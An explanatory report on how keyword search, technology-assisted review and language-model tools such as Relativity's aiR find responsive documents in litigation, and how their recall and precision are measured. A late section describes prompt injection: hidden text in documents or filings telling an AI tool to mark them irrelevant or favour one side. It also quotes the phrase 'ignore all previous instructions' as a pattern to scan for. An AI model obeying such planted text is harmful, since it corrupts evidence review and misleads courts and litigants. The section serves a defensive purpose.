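# AI tools for finding documentary evidence in legal proceedings: how they are used, checked and challenged

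## What discovery requires and how a document review is judged

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must find and hand over documents that bear on the case. English courts call it disclosure. Most of the documents are now electronic, including emails, chat messages, spreadsheets and, more recently, logs of people's conversations with AI systems. A large company may hold millions of them. Lawyers use software to help decide which ones to hand over, but a lawyer must still sign for the result. With technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label a small set of documents and the software predicts how they would have labelled the rest. Some newer tools use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which follow written instructions and don't need labelled examples.

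The requesting party asks for documents, and the producing party searches its records and hands them over. In most large cases, each side plays both roles. A document is responsive if it falls within the request, and the producing party must then hand it over unless it is privileged, as confidential legal advice is.

### Why a party must search its own files

A litigant must search for the evidence against itself because no one else is in a position to do it. Suppose a factory owner sues a pump maker, alleging that the maker knew its seals failed in heat. The proof of what the maker knew is on the maker's own servers. In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), the US Supreme Court reasoned that proper litigation depends on both sides knowing all the relevant facts, so either party may compel the other to "disgorge" what it has. A party could no longer resist a request by calling it a "fishing expedition".

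*Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires each side to disclose some documents at the outset without waiting for a request, but only those it may use to support its own case. The pump maker need not disclose the rest, including the damaging ones, until the factory owner asks for them.

### One email, from the server to the courtroom

Suppose that in March 2023 an engineer at the pump maker wrote to a manager that the seals were softening above 80 degrees and that someone should tell the customers. The trade's standard diagram of discovery, from the industry body EDRM, divides the work of finding and presenting such a message into identification, preservation, collection, processing, review, analysis, production and presentation.

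Identification means working out whose mailboxes and which systems may hold relevant records. Preservation starts once the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. It tells staff to keep what they have and switches off any automatic deletion that would erase the engineer's old mail. A technician then collects a copy of the mailbox. In processing, software extracts the text and the metadata (who sent the message, to whom and when), removes duplicates and often narrows the collection by date, person or search term.

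The next stage is review, where most of the AI tools are used. A person or a tool must decide whether the email is responsive and whether it is privileged. If the engineer had been writing to the company's lawyer for legal advice, the company could withhold the email, but it would have to tell the other side and describe the email well enough for them to assess the claim of privilege. The company's lawyers also analyse the documents to learn who knew what and when. If the email is responsive and not privileged, it goes to the factory owner's lawyers in the production. They may put it to the manager in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) and later show it to a jury. The judge decides separately whether the jury may see it, because a party can be entitled to receive a document that the court would not admit as evidence.

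In practice the steps repeat. A name in the copy line of one email may send the lawyers back to collect another mailbox.

The email can drop out at any of these points. If the engineer called the product "the blue unit", a search for "pump" excludes the message before any person or software reviews it. In *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2018) warn that such culling limits how much any later review can find. They add that lawyers too often check the quality of the review but ignore the documents already culled. Grossman and Cormack, who work at the University of Waterloo, have a stake in comparisons between methods because they developed one of the main TAR methods, but this limit applies to every method, including theirs.

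### The rules on asking, searching and signing

The factory owner's lawyers begin with a request under Rule 34. They must describe each item or category of documents with "reasonable particularity", and they may specify the electronic form in which they want it. The pump maker normally has 30 days to answer in writing. For each category, it must either agree to produce the documents or object and give specific reasons. If it objects, it must also state whether it is withholding documents on that ground. The factory owner's lawyers can therefore learn that documents are being withheld deliberately, but not that the review missed some, because the pump maker does not know that it has left them out.

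How far the company must search depends on Rule 26(b)(1), which lets a party obtain any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court weighs the importance of the issues, the amount in dispute, each side's access to the information and resources, how much the material would help to resolve the issues, and whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit. A $2 million search would be hard to justify in a contract dispute over $500,000, but much easier in a case about a drug that injured thousands of people. A company that can sort a million emails at modest cost has a weaker argument that the search is too burdensome.

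Rule 26(g) requires at least one lawyer in the case to sign every discovery response, or the party personally if it has no lawyer. The signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a "reasonable inquiry", the response is consistent with the rules, serves no improper purpose such as delay, and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome. If the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the court must sanction the lawyer, the client or both. A party that later learns its response was materially incomplete must correct it, unless the other side has already learned of the missing information.

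The signature does not guarantee that the production is complete. McConnell (2019), writing on a blog about drug and medical-device litigation, notes that "complete and correct" in Rule 26(g) applies to a party's initial disclosures and not to its answers to the other side's requests, though some plaintiffs' lawyers have argued otherwise. For those answers, the official committee note that McConnell quotes refers to a reasonable effort to make sure the client has provided what it has. Compliance therefore depends on the lawyer's effort, so a careful review can satisfy the rule even if it misses documents, while failing to make a real inquiry can breach it whatever the search turned up.

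In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD* governs disclosure in most cases in the Business and Property Courts. A party must disclose documents it knows to be damaging even without a court order, but no party is presumed to be entitled to a search of the other side's files. If the court orders a search, it must be reasonable and proportionate, the parties must discuss using TAR, and the disclosing party signs a certificate that it has disclosed all the adverse documents it knows of.

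### Why nobody can read everything

Lawyers long met these duties by having people read the documents one at a time. *Where the Money Goes*, a 2012 report by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras for the American research organisation RAND, explained why this was becoming unaffordable. The cost of a manual review is the number of documents multiplied by the time each one takes and the reader's hourly rate. Pace and Zakaras saw little room to lower the rate, because rates for temporary lawyers in the United States were probably already as low as they would go and sending the work abroad raised problems of security and supervision.

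RAND also saw little room to cut the time spent on each document. The fastest reading speed it found anyone claiming was about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. In 36 seconds a trained speed reader can skim about 600 words, a page and a half, and understand about half of it. Even at that pace, a million documents would take 10,000 hours, roughly five years of full-time work for one person. Vendors claimed 200 to 500 documents an hour for software that groups similar documents or gathers emails into conversations. RAND doubted that most large reviews could reach such speeds, because they require applying one decision to dozens or hundreds of documents at once. The remaining option was to reduce the number of documents people have to read, which is what TAR does.

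Review also accounted for most of the cost of producing electronic documents, typically 73% in RAND's cases, compared with 19% for processing and 8% for collection. These figures are medians from 57 cases at eight very large companies, and RAND said they could not represent all litigation. None of the companies was using TAR, then called predictive coding, for review at the time.

More recent estimates put the share lower. According to ComplexDiscovery (2026), a trade publication that models the industry's size each year, review took 62% of worldwide spending on these tasks in 2025, about $12.2 billion out of $19.6 billion. It forecasts that spending on review will rise to $14.6 billion by 2030, but that review's share will fall to 52% because spending on the other tasks will grow faster. ComplexDiscovery's *Market Intelligence* series gives two reasons: AI has cut the human labour that each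 document needs, and lawyers must now collect from many more places, such as Slack, Microsoft Teams, phones and the logs of AI chatbots. I would not put weight on the exact size of the fall, because these numbers come from a proprietary model that reconciles other people's published estimates, and a worldwide total is only loosely comparable with the medians of 57 cases. Review is still the largest cost in both sets of figures.

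### Who is exposed when the review goes wrong

The producing lawyer has signed. Berman (2025), writing on EDRM's website, reports that in *Grullon v. Lewis* a federal court in New York found a breach of the rule because counsel had left the client to run its own searches with little supervision. The court held that counsel must be actively involved in the searching. A lawyer who left the searching to software, and looked no further, would probably fare no better.

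The requesting lawyer receives only the documents that the other side's review marked responsive, and nothing in the production shows what the review set aside. If the engineer's email is missing, the factory owner's lawyer will probably never know unless a reply to it turns up. The lawyer can ask the court to compel a fuller answer, and Rule 37 treats an incomplete response as a failure to respond. But filing that motion on suspicion alone is risky, because a party that loses it, or its lawyer, must usually pay the other side's expenses unless the motion was substantially justified.

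The judge must rule on whether the search was good enough without having seen the documents, relying on the lawyers' descriptions of what they did and some numbers. American courts have accepted TAR in principle since 2012, but that does not settle whether a particular company used it competently on a particular set of emails.

### Recall, precision, richness and elusion

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 documents, 100 are responsive. A tool marks 150 as responsive, and 80 of those are correct.

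| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool marks as responsive | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Tool sets aside | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 documents are responsive, and a review marks 150 as responsive, 80 of them correctly. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of the marked documents that are responsive, here 80 out of 150, or 53%. Low recall hurts the requesting party, who never gets the missing 20 documents. Low precision first affects the producing party, who must either pay people to remove the 70 wrongly marked documents or hand over material that the requesting party was not entitled to see. Improving one measure often worsens the other. For example, a tool that marked all 1,000 documents would have perfect recall but 10% precision.

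Richness is the share of the whole collection that is responsive, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Elusion is the share of the set-aside documents (also called the null set) that are responsive, here 20 out of 850, or 2.4%.

Low elusion can be badly misleading when richness is also low. If 100,000 documents include 1,000 responsive ones, and a tool marks 1,000 documents but gets only 200 right, the 99,000 set-aside documents contain 800 that the other side should have had. Elusion is 0.8%, a third of the figure in the first example, but recall has dropped to 20%. Plain accuracy has the same weakness. In the first example, the tool classifies 910 of the 1,000 documents correctly, but a tool that marked nothing would classify about 900 correctly.

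Recall also depends on which collection it is measured against. Suppose a keyword search had already discarded 4,000 other documents, 60 of them responsive, before the 1,000 were reviewed. The company then collected 160 responsive documents in total, and the review found 80 of them, so recall is 50%. A lawyer who reports 80% is correct about the 1,000 documents but leaves out the keyword search, which lost 60 responsive documents, compared with the 20 the review missed.

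People also miss documents, so recall and precision apply to manual review as well as to TAR. Grossman and Cormack object to the common belief that lawyers who review manually can ignore these measures.

People also disagree about which documents are responsive. From earlier research, Grossman and Cormack estimate that if two competent reviewers each picked 100 relevant documents from the same collection, only about 67 would be on both lists. Measured against the other, each reviewer would have about 67% recall and 67% precision, even though both are competent. RAND describes a study in which seven teams of lawyers with similar training and the same instructions judged 12,000 groups of related documents. The lowest team found 23% of the groups responsive and the highest 54%. RAND attributed such disagreement to human error in applying the criteria, while Grossman and Cormack think it persists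 however skilled the reviewers and however precise the criteria. On RAND's view, a more careful reader could supply a true count of the responsive documents. Grossman and Cormack's view implies that no such count exists, so a recall figure partly measures how far the tool agrees with whoever checked it. On either view, a gap of a few points between two reviews may mean very little.

In a real case, nobody knows at the start that 100 documents are responsive. The lawyers can read the 150 documents the tool marked and count the 80 that are responsive. To count the 20 the tool missed, they would have to read all 850 documents it set aside, which is the work they bought it to avoid. So they read a random sample of the 850 and estimate how many were missed, with some sampling error.

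## How the tools sort documents and how a review is set up

Suppose the pump maker's collection contains 200,000 documents after the technician removes duplicates, and 4,000 of them fall within the factory owner's request for documents about seals failing in heat. Richness is then 2%, though nobody knows that yet. The company's lawyers can search for words, train software on their own decisions, or write instructions for a language model. Many reviews combine these methods, which differ in what the lawyers must supply and in whether a person reads each document before it goes to the other side.

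### Keyword search

A Boolean search string joins words with operators such as AND and OR. The lawyers might try (seal* OR gasket*) AND (soft* OR fail* OR melt*), where the asterisk stands for any ending. This search finds the engineer's email about seals softening above 80 degrees. It also returns a message about a sealed bid that failed, and it misses a manager's remark that "the blue unit won't survive a summer in Phoenix". The lawyers could add "blue unit" to the string, but only if they already knew the nickname.

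People who search with Boolean queries can badly overestimate how many of the relevant documents they have found. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, describe a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which lawyers and paralegals wrote Boolean queries for 51 requests. They searched until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request, but on average they had about 20%. Roughly 80% of what they retrieved was relevant, so the results gave little sign that so much was missing. Blair and Maron found out how much was missing by adding related words to the queries and sampling what came back.

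The method works better when a team that includes a linguist writes a large set of rules, tests them on samples and adds to them. Grossman and Cormack report that at least one such system has compared well with people reading every document, but building the rules takes a lot of specialist work.

Reviewers can also use keywords just to find a first responsive document for training the software. A poor search then only wastes some time.

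### Early technology-assisted review

The first TAR systems relied on the lawyers' decisions about documents instead of their list of words. A senior lawyer labels perhaps 2,000 documents as responsive or not. The software then fits a classifier, which in a simple system is a list of weights, one for each word. "Softening" appears often in the responsive documents and rarely in the others, so it gets a high weight, while "canteen" gets a negative one. The software adds up the weights of the words in each of the 200,000 documents and ranks the documents by the total, and the lawyers choose a cut-off. People generally read the documents above the cut-off before production and leave the rest unread.

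A person chooses the training documents in simple passive learning. In simple active learning, the software chooses all but the first batch. It usually picks the documents whose classification is least certain, because labelling those improves the classifier most.

Both approaches need responsive examples. In a test on Reuters news stories described in Cormack and Grossman's 2015 paper, the classifier failed on the two subjects that had no responsive examples in the training set. Random sampling is a slow way to find such examples. At 2% richness, a lawyer must read 50 random documents on average to find one. Many of these systems also use a control set, a separate random sample that lawyers label to decide when the training is good enough and where to put the cut-off. In the pump case, a control set containing 100 responsive documents would take about 5,000 labels, in addition to those needed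 for training.

Lawyers also keep collecting documents for months or years during the review. Omrani, Yang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Bar* (2024) that labelling therefore has to be done repeatedly. Several of them work for Relativity, which sells review software.

### Continuous active learning

Continuous active learning (CAL) has no separate training stage. Reviewers work through the documents that currently score highest, and every label they add changes the ranking of the rest. In Cormack and Grossman's 2015 version, the steps are:

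1. The lawyers supply one responsive document. If they have none, they can make one up from the text of the factory owner's request.
2. The software adds 100 random documents and provisionally treats them as not responsive. At 2% richness about two of those labels will be wrong, but the software discards all 100 after each round.
3. The software fits a classifier, scores the collection and shows a reviewer the top document.
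4. The reviewer labels it, and the label joins the training set.
5. The software repeats the process from step 2 with growing batches: one document, then two, then three, and later about a tenth more each time.

This can help the search find documents that don't use the lawyers' terms. Once reviewers have accepted several messages that mention both softening seals and "the blue unit", the tool gives more weight to the words "blue" and "unit". The manager's remark about Phoenix then ranks higher, even though it mentions neither pumps nor seals.

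Most of the early documents are responsive, but fewer of the later ones are. Grossman and Cormack suggest ending the review when reviewers have rejected over 1,000 more documents than they have accepted. If they have accepted 3,800 documents, they stop after rejecting about 4,800. By then they have read about 8,600 of the 200,000 documents, including every one they will produce, so they generally don't need a second reading.

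The yield can also fall while responsive documents remain, because those documents may use language unlike anything the reviewers have labelled, as test reports in German from a laboratory abroad might. Lawyers therefore usually check a sample of the unread documents before they end the review.

Reviews often save less reading than this example. McQuillen and McCann (2026), in *AI and the evolution of document review and production*, describe reviews at the Australian law firm MinterEllison that typically start with 500 to 1,000 labelled documents. They say these reviews usually avoid 20 to 40% of the reading, compared with 96% in the pump case. Much of the difference could come from richness. If 80 or 90% of the documents are responsive, and a person must read each one before it is produced, reviewers have to read nearly the whole collection.

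### Scalable CAL

The amount of reading CAL requires rises with the number of responsive documents. If 60,000 of the pump maker's documents were responsive, people would have to read all 60,000 and many others. *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification* (Cormack and Grossman, 2016) proposed a version for such cases, called S-CAL, in which people label only a sample and the software classifies the rest.

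The patent *Systems and methods for a scalable continuous active learning approach* describes the procedure, which starts as CAL does. Once the batches pass a certain size, reviewers label only part of each one. Suppose the software takes the 100 highest-scoring documents and reviewers label a random 30 of them. If 21 of those are responsive, the estimate for the whole batch is 70. The software then retrains, takes a larger batch and continues until it has worked through the pool, which may be the whole collection or a random sample of it.

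Because the batches keep growing, a much larger pool needs only a few more batches. If each batch is a tenth larger than the one before and reviewers label 30 documents from each, doubling the pool adds about seven batches, or a little over 200 labels.

The batch estimates add up to an estimate of how many responsive documents there are and how far down the ranking they lie. For the pump maker, the result might look like this:

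| Documents above the cut-off | Estimated responsive documents among them | Estimated recall | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,200 | 80% | 64% |
| 9,000 | 3,600 | 90% | 40% |
| 30,000 | 3,900 | 97.5% | 13% |

The lawyers choose the cut-off after seeing these figures. Moving it from 9,000 documents to 30,000 would add 21,000 documents, about 300 of them responsive. The lawyers can use those numbers when they argue about the cut-off under the proportionality rule. They must also decide whether people will read the documents above the cut-off before production.

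Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, ran S-CAL on 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid litigation, using 2,000 labels from junior contract lawyers. Converting the documents to numerical form took less than an hour, and training and running the software then took eight seconds on ordinary hardware. The estimates still depend on how the people labelling the documents understood the request. If they misunderstood it, the curve measures how well the software finds documents that match their mistaken reading.

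### Generative AI review

With generative AI review, the lawyers write down what makes a document responsive, much as they would for a team of temporary reviewers. The software sends those instructions to a large language model with each document in the collection, one at a time.

Relativity's tool of this kind is called aiR Review. Omrani and colleagues describe the prototype they built in 2024. It used the parts of the lawyers' written guidance on responsiveness, people and terms, but not the parts on privilege. It then used a fixed template to prompt the model to quote passages suggesting the document was responsive, give reasons for and against, and assign a score.

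According to Relativity's *aiR for Review*, aiR's model learns nothing from the documents it has already reviewed. To correct a mistake, the lawyers have to change the instructions and run the documents again, whereas in continuous active learning (CAL), a reviewer who corrects one mistake changes the ranking of everything still unread.

Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* lists what comes back. For the engineer's email, the result might be:

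- a prediction that the document is relevant, with a score of 4
- a rationale: an engineer reports to a manager that the seals soften above 80 degrees
- a consideration on the other side: the email does not name the pump, so the prediction assumes it is the one in dispute
- a citation: the sentence about the seals, quoted from the email

A score of 4 means highly relevant, 3 relevant, 2 borderline and 1 not relevant. A 0 means the document has no useful content or is very clearly irrelevant, and -1 means an error. The software compares each quotation with the text it sent to the model and marks the result as an error if it finds no match. This should catch an invented quotation, but it does not test the reasoning, and Omrani and colleagues warn that an explanation can rest on facts the model has made up.

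The lawyers still have to choose a cut-off, which in practice means deciding whether borderline documents count as responsive. Cormack and Grossman (2026) object that this leaves two usable settings and no principled way to choose between them, whereas S-CAL estimates the whole curve. They are defending their own method, but a scale with so few steps does limit the lawyers' choice.

The lawyers also decide how much authority to give the tool's predictions. aiR stores its predictions separately from the reviewers' decisions, and they don't count until someone copies them across. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a 2026 dispute in an antitrust case, LinkedIn used aiR's predictions as the final decisions on responsiveness. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow the collection to 204,444 documents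 for aiR to review. The review used no training set, and people checked samples from each category of result.

### Writing and testing the instruction

The factory owner's request might ask for "any and all documents concerning, relating to or evidencing any failure, defect or degradation of the seals in the Model 40 pump". Relativity's *Developing prompt criteria* advises lawyers not to paste in such requests, because they are often too long and complex to give good results. It recommends summarising what is relevant in five to ten sentences, with separate fields for an overview of the case, people and their aliases, organisations, and unusual terms. Together, these must fit within 15,000 characters. Relativity's *Best practices* adds that lawyers should describe the case in plain language, avoid phrases such as "any and all", and define nicknames and code words that an outsider would not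 know.

A first attempt might read:

> A document is relevant if it discusses seals in the Model 40 pump softening, leaking or failing at high temperature. Emails, test results and reports about such failures are relevant. Documents that concern only other pump models are not relevant.

The lawyers run this on 50 documents that people have already labelled. Suppose the tool and the lawyers disagree about four of them.

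The tool rejected the manager's remark about Phoenix because the model had no information about what "the blue unit" was. It also rejected a customer's complaint about water on a boiler-room floor because the complaint did not mention temperature. The third document was a covering note that said "see attached". A lawyer had marked it responsive because of the attached test report, but the tool had only the note. Relativity's *Revising the prompt criteria* warns that aiR cannot match such a decision, so rewording the criteria won't help. The fourth disagreement was the lawyer's mistake, because the document concerned a different pump.

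The lawyers correct the label and add two sentences:

> "The blue unit" means the Model 40 pump. Customer complaints about leaks from a Model 40 are relevant whether or not they mention temperature.

The lawyers run the 50 documents again and then try 50 new ones, because they may have fitted their wording to the quirks of the first set. In its January 2026 page on revision, Relativity tells users to continue until the tool predicts the human decision on every test document, while in its September page on prompt criteria it asks only for reasonable agreement. The September advice is safer because even competent reviewers disagree, so a perfect match may mean that the instruction reflects one person's habits.

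Success on the test set is weak evidence of how the tool will perform on the whole collection, because Relativity recommends a sample in which 50 to 75% of the documents are relevant. Suppose that 30 of the 50 test documents are responsive, and the tool finds 27 of them but wrongly marks 2 of the other 20, for a precision of 93%. If 4,000 of the pump maker's 200,000 documents are responsive and the tool makes errors at the same rates, it would correctly mark 3,600 and wrongly mark 19,600, and precision would be about 16%. The small sample is useful for finding faults in the wording, but the lawyers need a different sample to measure the review.

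### Fixing the wording and recording the version

The lawyers may later have to show which version of the instructions produced which decision. aiR saves the instructions as a numbered version each time someone runs them, and any later edit creates a new version. Relativity's *Managing aiR Review jobs* describes a log that records who ran each job and when, the versions of the instructions and of aiR, and how many documents were processed successfully, failed or received no result.

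Lawyers can keep their instructions unchanged, but the vendor controls the rest of the system. The aiR version number does not correspond to a single language model. In September 2026, Relativity listed five OpenAI models behind its AI systems, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and warned that an update could change the results even if the instructions stayed the same.

This matters when documents arrive in stages. If the pump maker reviews most of its files in March and another 20,000 in May, after an update, the tool may sort the two groups differently even with the same instruction. A sensible precaution is to keep the labelled test documents and run them again whenever the version number changes.

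An update can also change what a score means. Before the 14 April 2026 version of aiR, a score of 0 meant junk, such as a system file or an empty document. Since then, 0 has also covered readable documents that are very clearly irrelevant. A team that used the 0s to list unreadable files would need another way to identify them.

Scores can vary between runs even without an update. Relativity says that the shifts are slight, typically between neighbouring levels such as 1 and 2, and that a drop from 4 to 1 is rare. But the cut-off often lies between 1 and 2, so a small shift can decide whether the other side gets the document. Lawyers should keep the original output, because a second run may not reproduce it. By contrast, a saved classifier of the simple kind used in TAR is a fixed list of weights, so it gives the same text the same score every time.

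### Tools that answer questions

Lawyers can also ask questions about a collection. In Relativity's Assist, for example, a lawyer might type "Who knew that the seals were softening before June 2023?" A language model turns the question into search queries, the software retrieves the passages that match best, and the model writes an answer with links to the documents.

Relativity's *Assist (aiR Assist)* states that the tool does not review each document and is not meant for "find everything" searches. It works best when the evidence is in a few focused documents. If 40 emails bear on the question and the search retrieves passages from 12, the answer uses only those 12. Two lawyers may get different answers to the same question if they have access to different files. The tool can help a lawyer understand the facts early, find documents for a test sample, or look for gaps in what the other side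 has produced. It cannot show that the company has met a request, because most of the collection is never labeled.

Newer products let the software do more of the searching. In August 2026, Relativity (2026) announced claiR, a conversational tool, with three large law firms as its first users. The company also lets outside AI assistants connect to its platform. An AI agent, a system that chooses its own next steps, can run a series of searches, following up names or dates that appear in the results. This may well find more than a single question would. But documents that no search retrieved are still unlabelled, so the lawyers cannot work out recall from the agent's answer.

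### Documents the software cannot read properly

Most of these tools work on text that other software has extracted from the file. If the file is a scan, the text comes from optical character recognition, which identifies letters by their shapes. If it reads "seal" as "sea1", a keyword search for "seal" misses the word. Cormack and Grossman's 2015 version of CAL used only words that occurred at least twice in the collection, so it would ignore a misreading that appeared only once. A language model can often work out a garbled word from the rest of the sentence, but it can't recover a paragraph that the recognition software missed.

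Text review can also miss evidence in pictures and spreadsheets. A photograph of a melted seal may contain no text, and a table of test temperatures loses the red shading that marked the failures when it is reduced to text. Relativity advises against using aiR's text review on images, videos or spreadsheets with heavy formulas. Its separate Vision analysis accepts JPEG, GIF and PNG files, but someone must first extract any photograph that was pasted into a written report.

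Relativity's *Creating an aiR Review project* limits documents to between 0.05 and 300 kilobytes of extracted text, and warns that many documents above 150 kilobytes, roughly 25,000 English words, will return errors and no results. The lower limit is about 50 characters, so aiR would not review the 33-character chat message "Seals failing again. Tell no one." if the company collected it as a separate document. For documents that are too long, Relativity's documentation describes an error message. This is safer than cutting a long contract short, because a decision based on the first half would look like any other.

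Failed documents can be overlooked even when the tool flags them. aiR gives a failed document a score of -1, so a lawyer who sets aside everything below 2 will set aside the failures as well. In an experiment by Omrani and colleagues, a small number of calls to the model failed, and the researchers noticed only later in the analysis. The lawyers should check that the documents with results, the failures and the skipped documents add up to the number they submitted. They also need a count of the files they never submitted because of file type or size. People then have to review all the documents the tool could not.

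A legible email can still make no sense on its own. Suppose the manager replies to the engineer, "Agreed, leave it out of the customer notice." Read with the engineer's message, this reply is among the most important documents in the case, but alone it doesn't show what was to be left out. TAR classifiers usually have the same limitation, because they too score each document on its own content. Relativity suggests using email threading to keep only "inclusive" messages, which also contain the earlier exchange. This restores the context if the reply quoted the original, but it does not help with a chat message or an attachment stored as a separate document.

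### Text that acts as an instruction to the model

A language model receives the lawyers' instructions and the document together as text, and it may follow an instruction that appears in the document. Security specialists call this prompt injection. An employee who wanted to keep a memo out of the production could add an instruction in tiny white letters to classify it as irrelevant. A person reading the memo wouldn't see the line, but the model would receive it because text extraction discards colour and size. A company could also plant such text in the documents it hands over, to mislead the other side's tool.

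Ordinary TAR classifiers have no instructions for hidden text to override, so it can alter their scores only through the words it adds. Because aiR sends each document to the model separately, a planted line should affect only the result for the document that contains it. A question-answering tool combines passages from several documents, so a planted line in one could distort what the answer says about the others.

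The trade publication eDiscovery Today predicted in *Prompt Injection* (2025) that hidden instructions to AI tools would eventually appear in discovery data. The known cases so far involve papers filed with courts. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut case, a litigant without a lawyer hid white text telling any AI system to favour that side. A person noticed the text, rather than security software, according to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court sanctioned two lawyers for hidden text aimed at a court's AI tool. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, calls this the first reported sanction of its kind.

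A search found no published tests of whether discovery review tools follow such instructions. The closest evidence concerns filters that scan documents before they reach a language model. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) planted instructions in legal contracts, tested eleven of these filters and judged them all unusable. Two flagged all 510 clean contracts from a public collection, and others flagged almost nothing, whether or not the contract contained a planted instruction. Contracts are full of ordinary instructions, which makes planted ones hard to pick out.

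Language models did much better when the researchers prompted them to look for planted instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms on the clean contracts and scored every altered contract as more suspicious than its original. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly as well, but it flagged a harmless instruction addressed to a machine about 80% of the time. That weakness would matter for chatbot logs collected in discovery, which consist largely of instructions people gave a machine without the lawsuit in mind.

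The researchers work for Ivo AI and wrote the attacks themselves, and contracts are more uniform than most documents in a company's mailboxes. Their results support using a capable language model as a check but do not show how often a review tool would go wrong without one. The law firm Holland & Hart, in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, recommends examining the extracted text, metadata and text layers of an opponent's filings for concealed content. A producing party can check its own collection by comparing the extracted text with the visible page, starting with documents that contain phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions".

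## Choosing between human reviewers, trained classifiers and language models

The pump maker can sort its 200,000 documents by paying people to read them, having people train a classifier, or having a lawyer write instructions for a language model. Researchers have published few direct comparisons, and most come from people who built, sell or use one of the methods. Every comparison also depends on somebody's opinion of which documents are responsive, because there is no other answer key to check the results against.

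### Early tests of human review

Lawyers long treated human review as the standard for judging software. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, tested that standard by having people repeat a review. Contract lawyers had already sorted Verizon's documents in response to a "second request", the US Justice Department's demand for more information about a proposed merger. Two new teams from a legal review company then judged a sample of the same documents, and two computer systems also classified them.

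The new teams and the original reviewers mostly picked different documents. Of the documents that either the original reviewers or the first new team marked responsive, both marked only 16%, according to figures that Cormack and Grossman take from the study. The overlap between the original reviewers and the second new team was also 16%.

The computer systems were at least as consistent as the people. OrcaTec (2010), the blog of Roitblat's software company, concluded that if review by lawyers is reasonable, so is any system that does as well. Doing as well as lawyers may meet a legal standard of reasonableness, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because a system can match a review that two other teams largely contradicted and still miss relevant documents.

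Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, made the stronger claim that TAR can do better than manual review. They used results from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a public exercise in which teams searched 569,034 emails. Two teams that used TAR did better than the exercise's official assessors could have done by reading every email. Only 0.3% to 1.5% of the emails were relevant, yet precision ranged from 67.3% (with recall of 86.5%) to 88.4% (with recall of 69.2%).

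The human results in that comparison were estimates of how the assessors would have performed on the whole collection. The TAR results came from two teams that did well in a research exercise, so a lawyer can't assume that a classifier trained hastily by tired reviewers would perform as well. But after these two studies, it was hard to argue that reading every document was the safe choice.

### A language model scored against past human decisions

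In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026), Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested Relativity's aiR on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier legal matter. The client and a discovery vendor helped select the sample, and aiR was scored against the labels that human reviewers had given the documents. The article reports recall of 83.9% and precision of 84.7%. An excerpt released before publication gave 89% and 85%.

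The results varied with the type of document. aiR was less dependable at issue coding, which means labelling each document with the issues it is relevant to. In the pump case, one issue might be whether the company knew about the seals, and another whether it warned its customers. aiR's accuracy often depended on the nuances of the issue.

The study used the human reviewers' labels as the correct answers, so it counted every disagreement as an error by aiR, even if aiR was right. The results therefore measure how closely aiR would have reproduced a review that people had already done, and they can't show which of the two was better.

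### The Redgrave study

In a working paper released by the US law firm Redgrave LLP in June 2026, Keeling, Mangum and two co-authors compared aiR with a team of human reviewers on the same documents. They used 45,004 documents from the collection on the drug maker Mallinckrodt in a public archive of opioid litigation. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that the company had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing its products. An email about a sales campaign did not qualify on its subject alone.

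Robinson (2026) describes the two reviews in *Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks*. Mangum revised the instructions for aiR 43 times over about 18 hours, then ran the final version once on the whole collection. In the other review, 24 contract reviewers from the vendor Cimplifi used Relativity Active Learning, a classifier that ranked the documents most likely to be relevant first. They read 34,409 documents in that order, which took 1,123 hours over seven working days. They then spent two more days, not counted in those hours, on the 10,595 documents below the classifier's cut-off.

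The reviewers did not know they were part of a study, according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). This matters because people who know they are being studied may work more carefully than usual.

Kevin Reiss, a Redgrave lawyer and another co-author, created the benchmark by reading a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results. He marked 73 responsive.

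| | aiR | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Found, of Reiss's 73 documents | 64 | 47 |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human hours reported | 18 | 1,123 |

The confidence intervals for recall don't overlap, so chance in the sampling is unlikely to explain the gap. The managed review missed more than a third of Reiss's documents, although its own quality check had put recall at 100%.

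aiR's precision looks far worse here than the 84.7% in the earlier study, but richness could account for much of the difference. aiR wrongly marked about 160 of the 927 documents that Reiss rejected, or 17%. If half the collection had been responsive, the same error rates would have produced a precision of about 84%.

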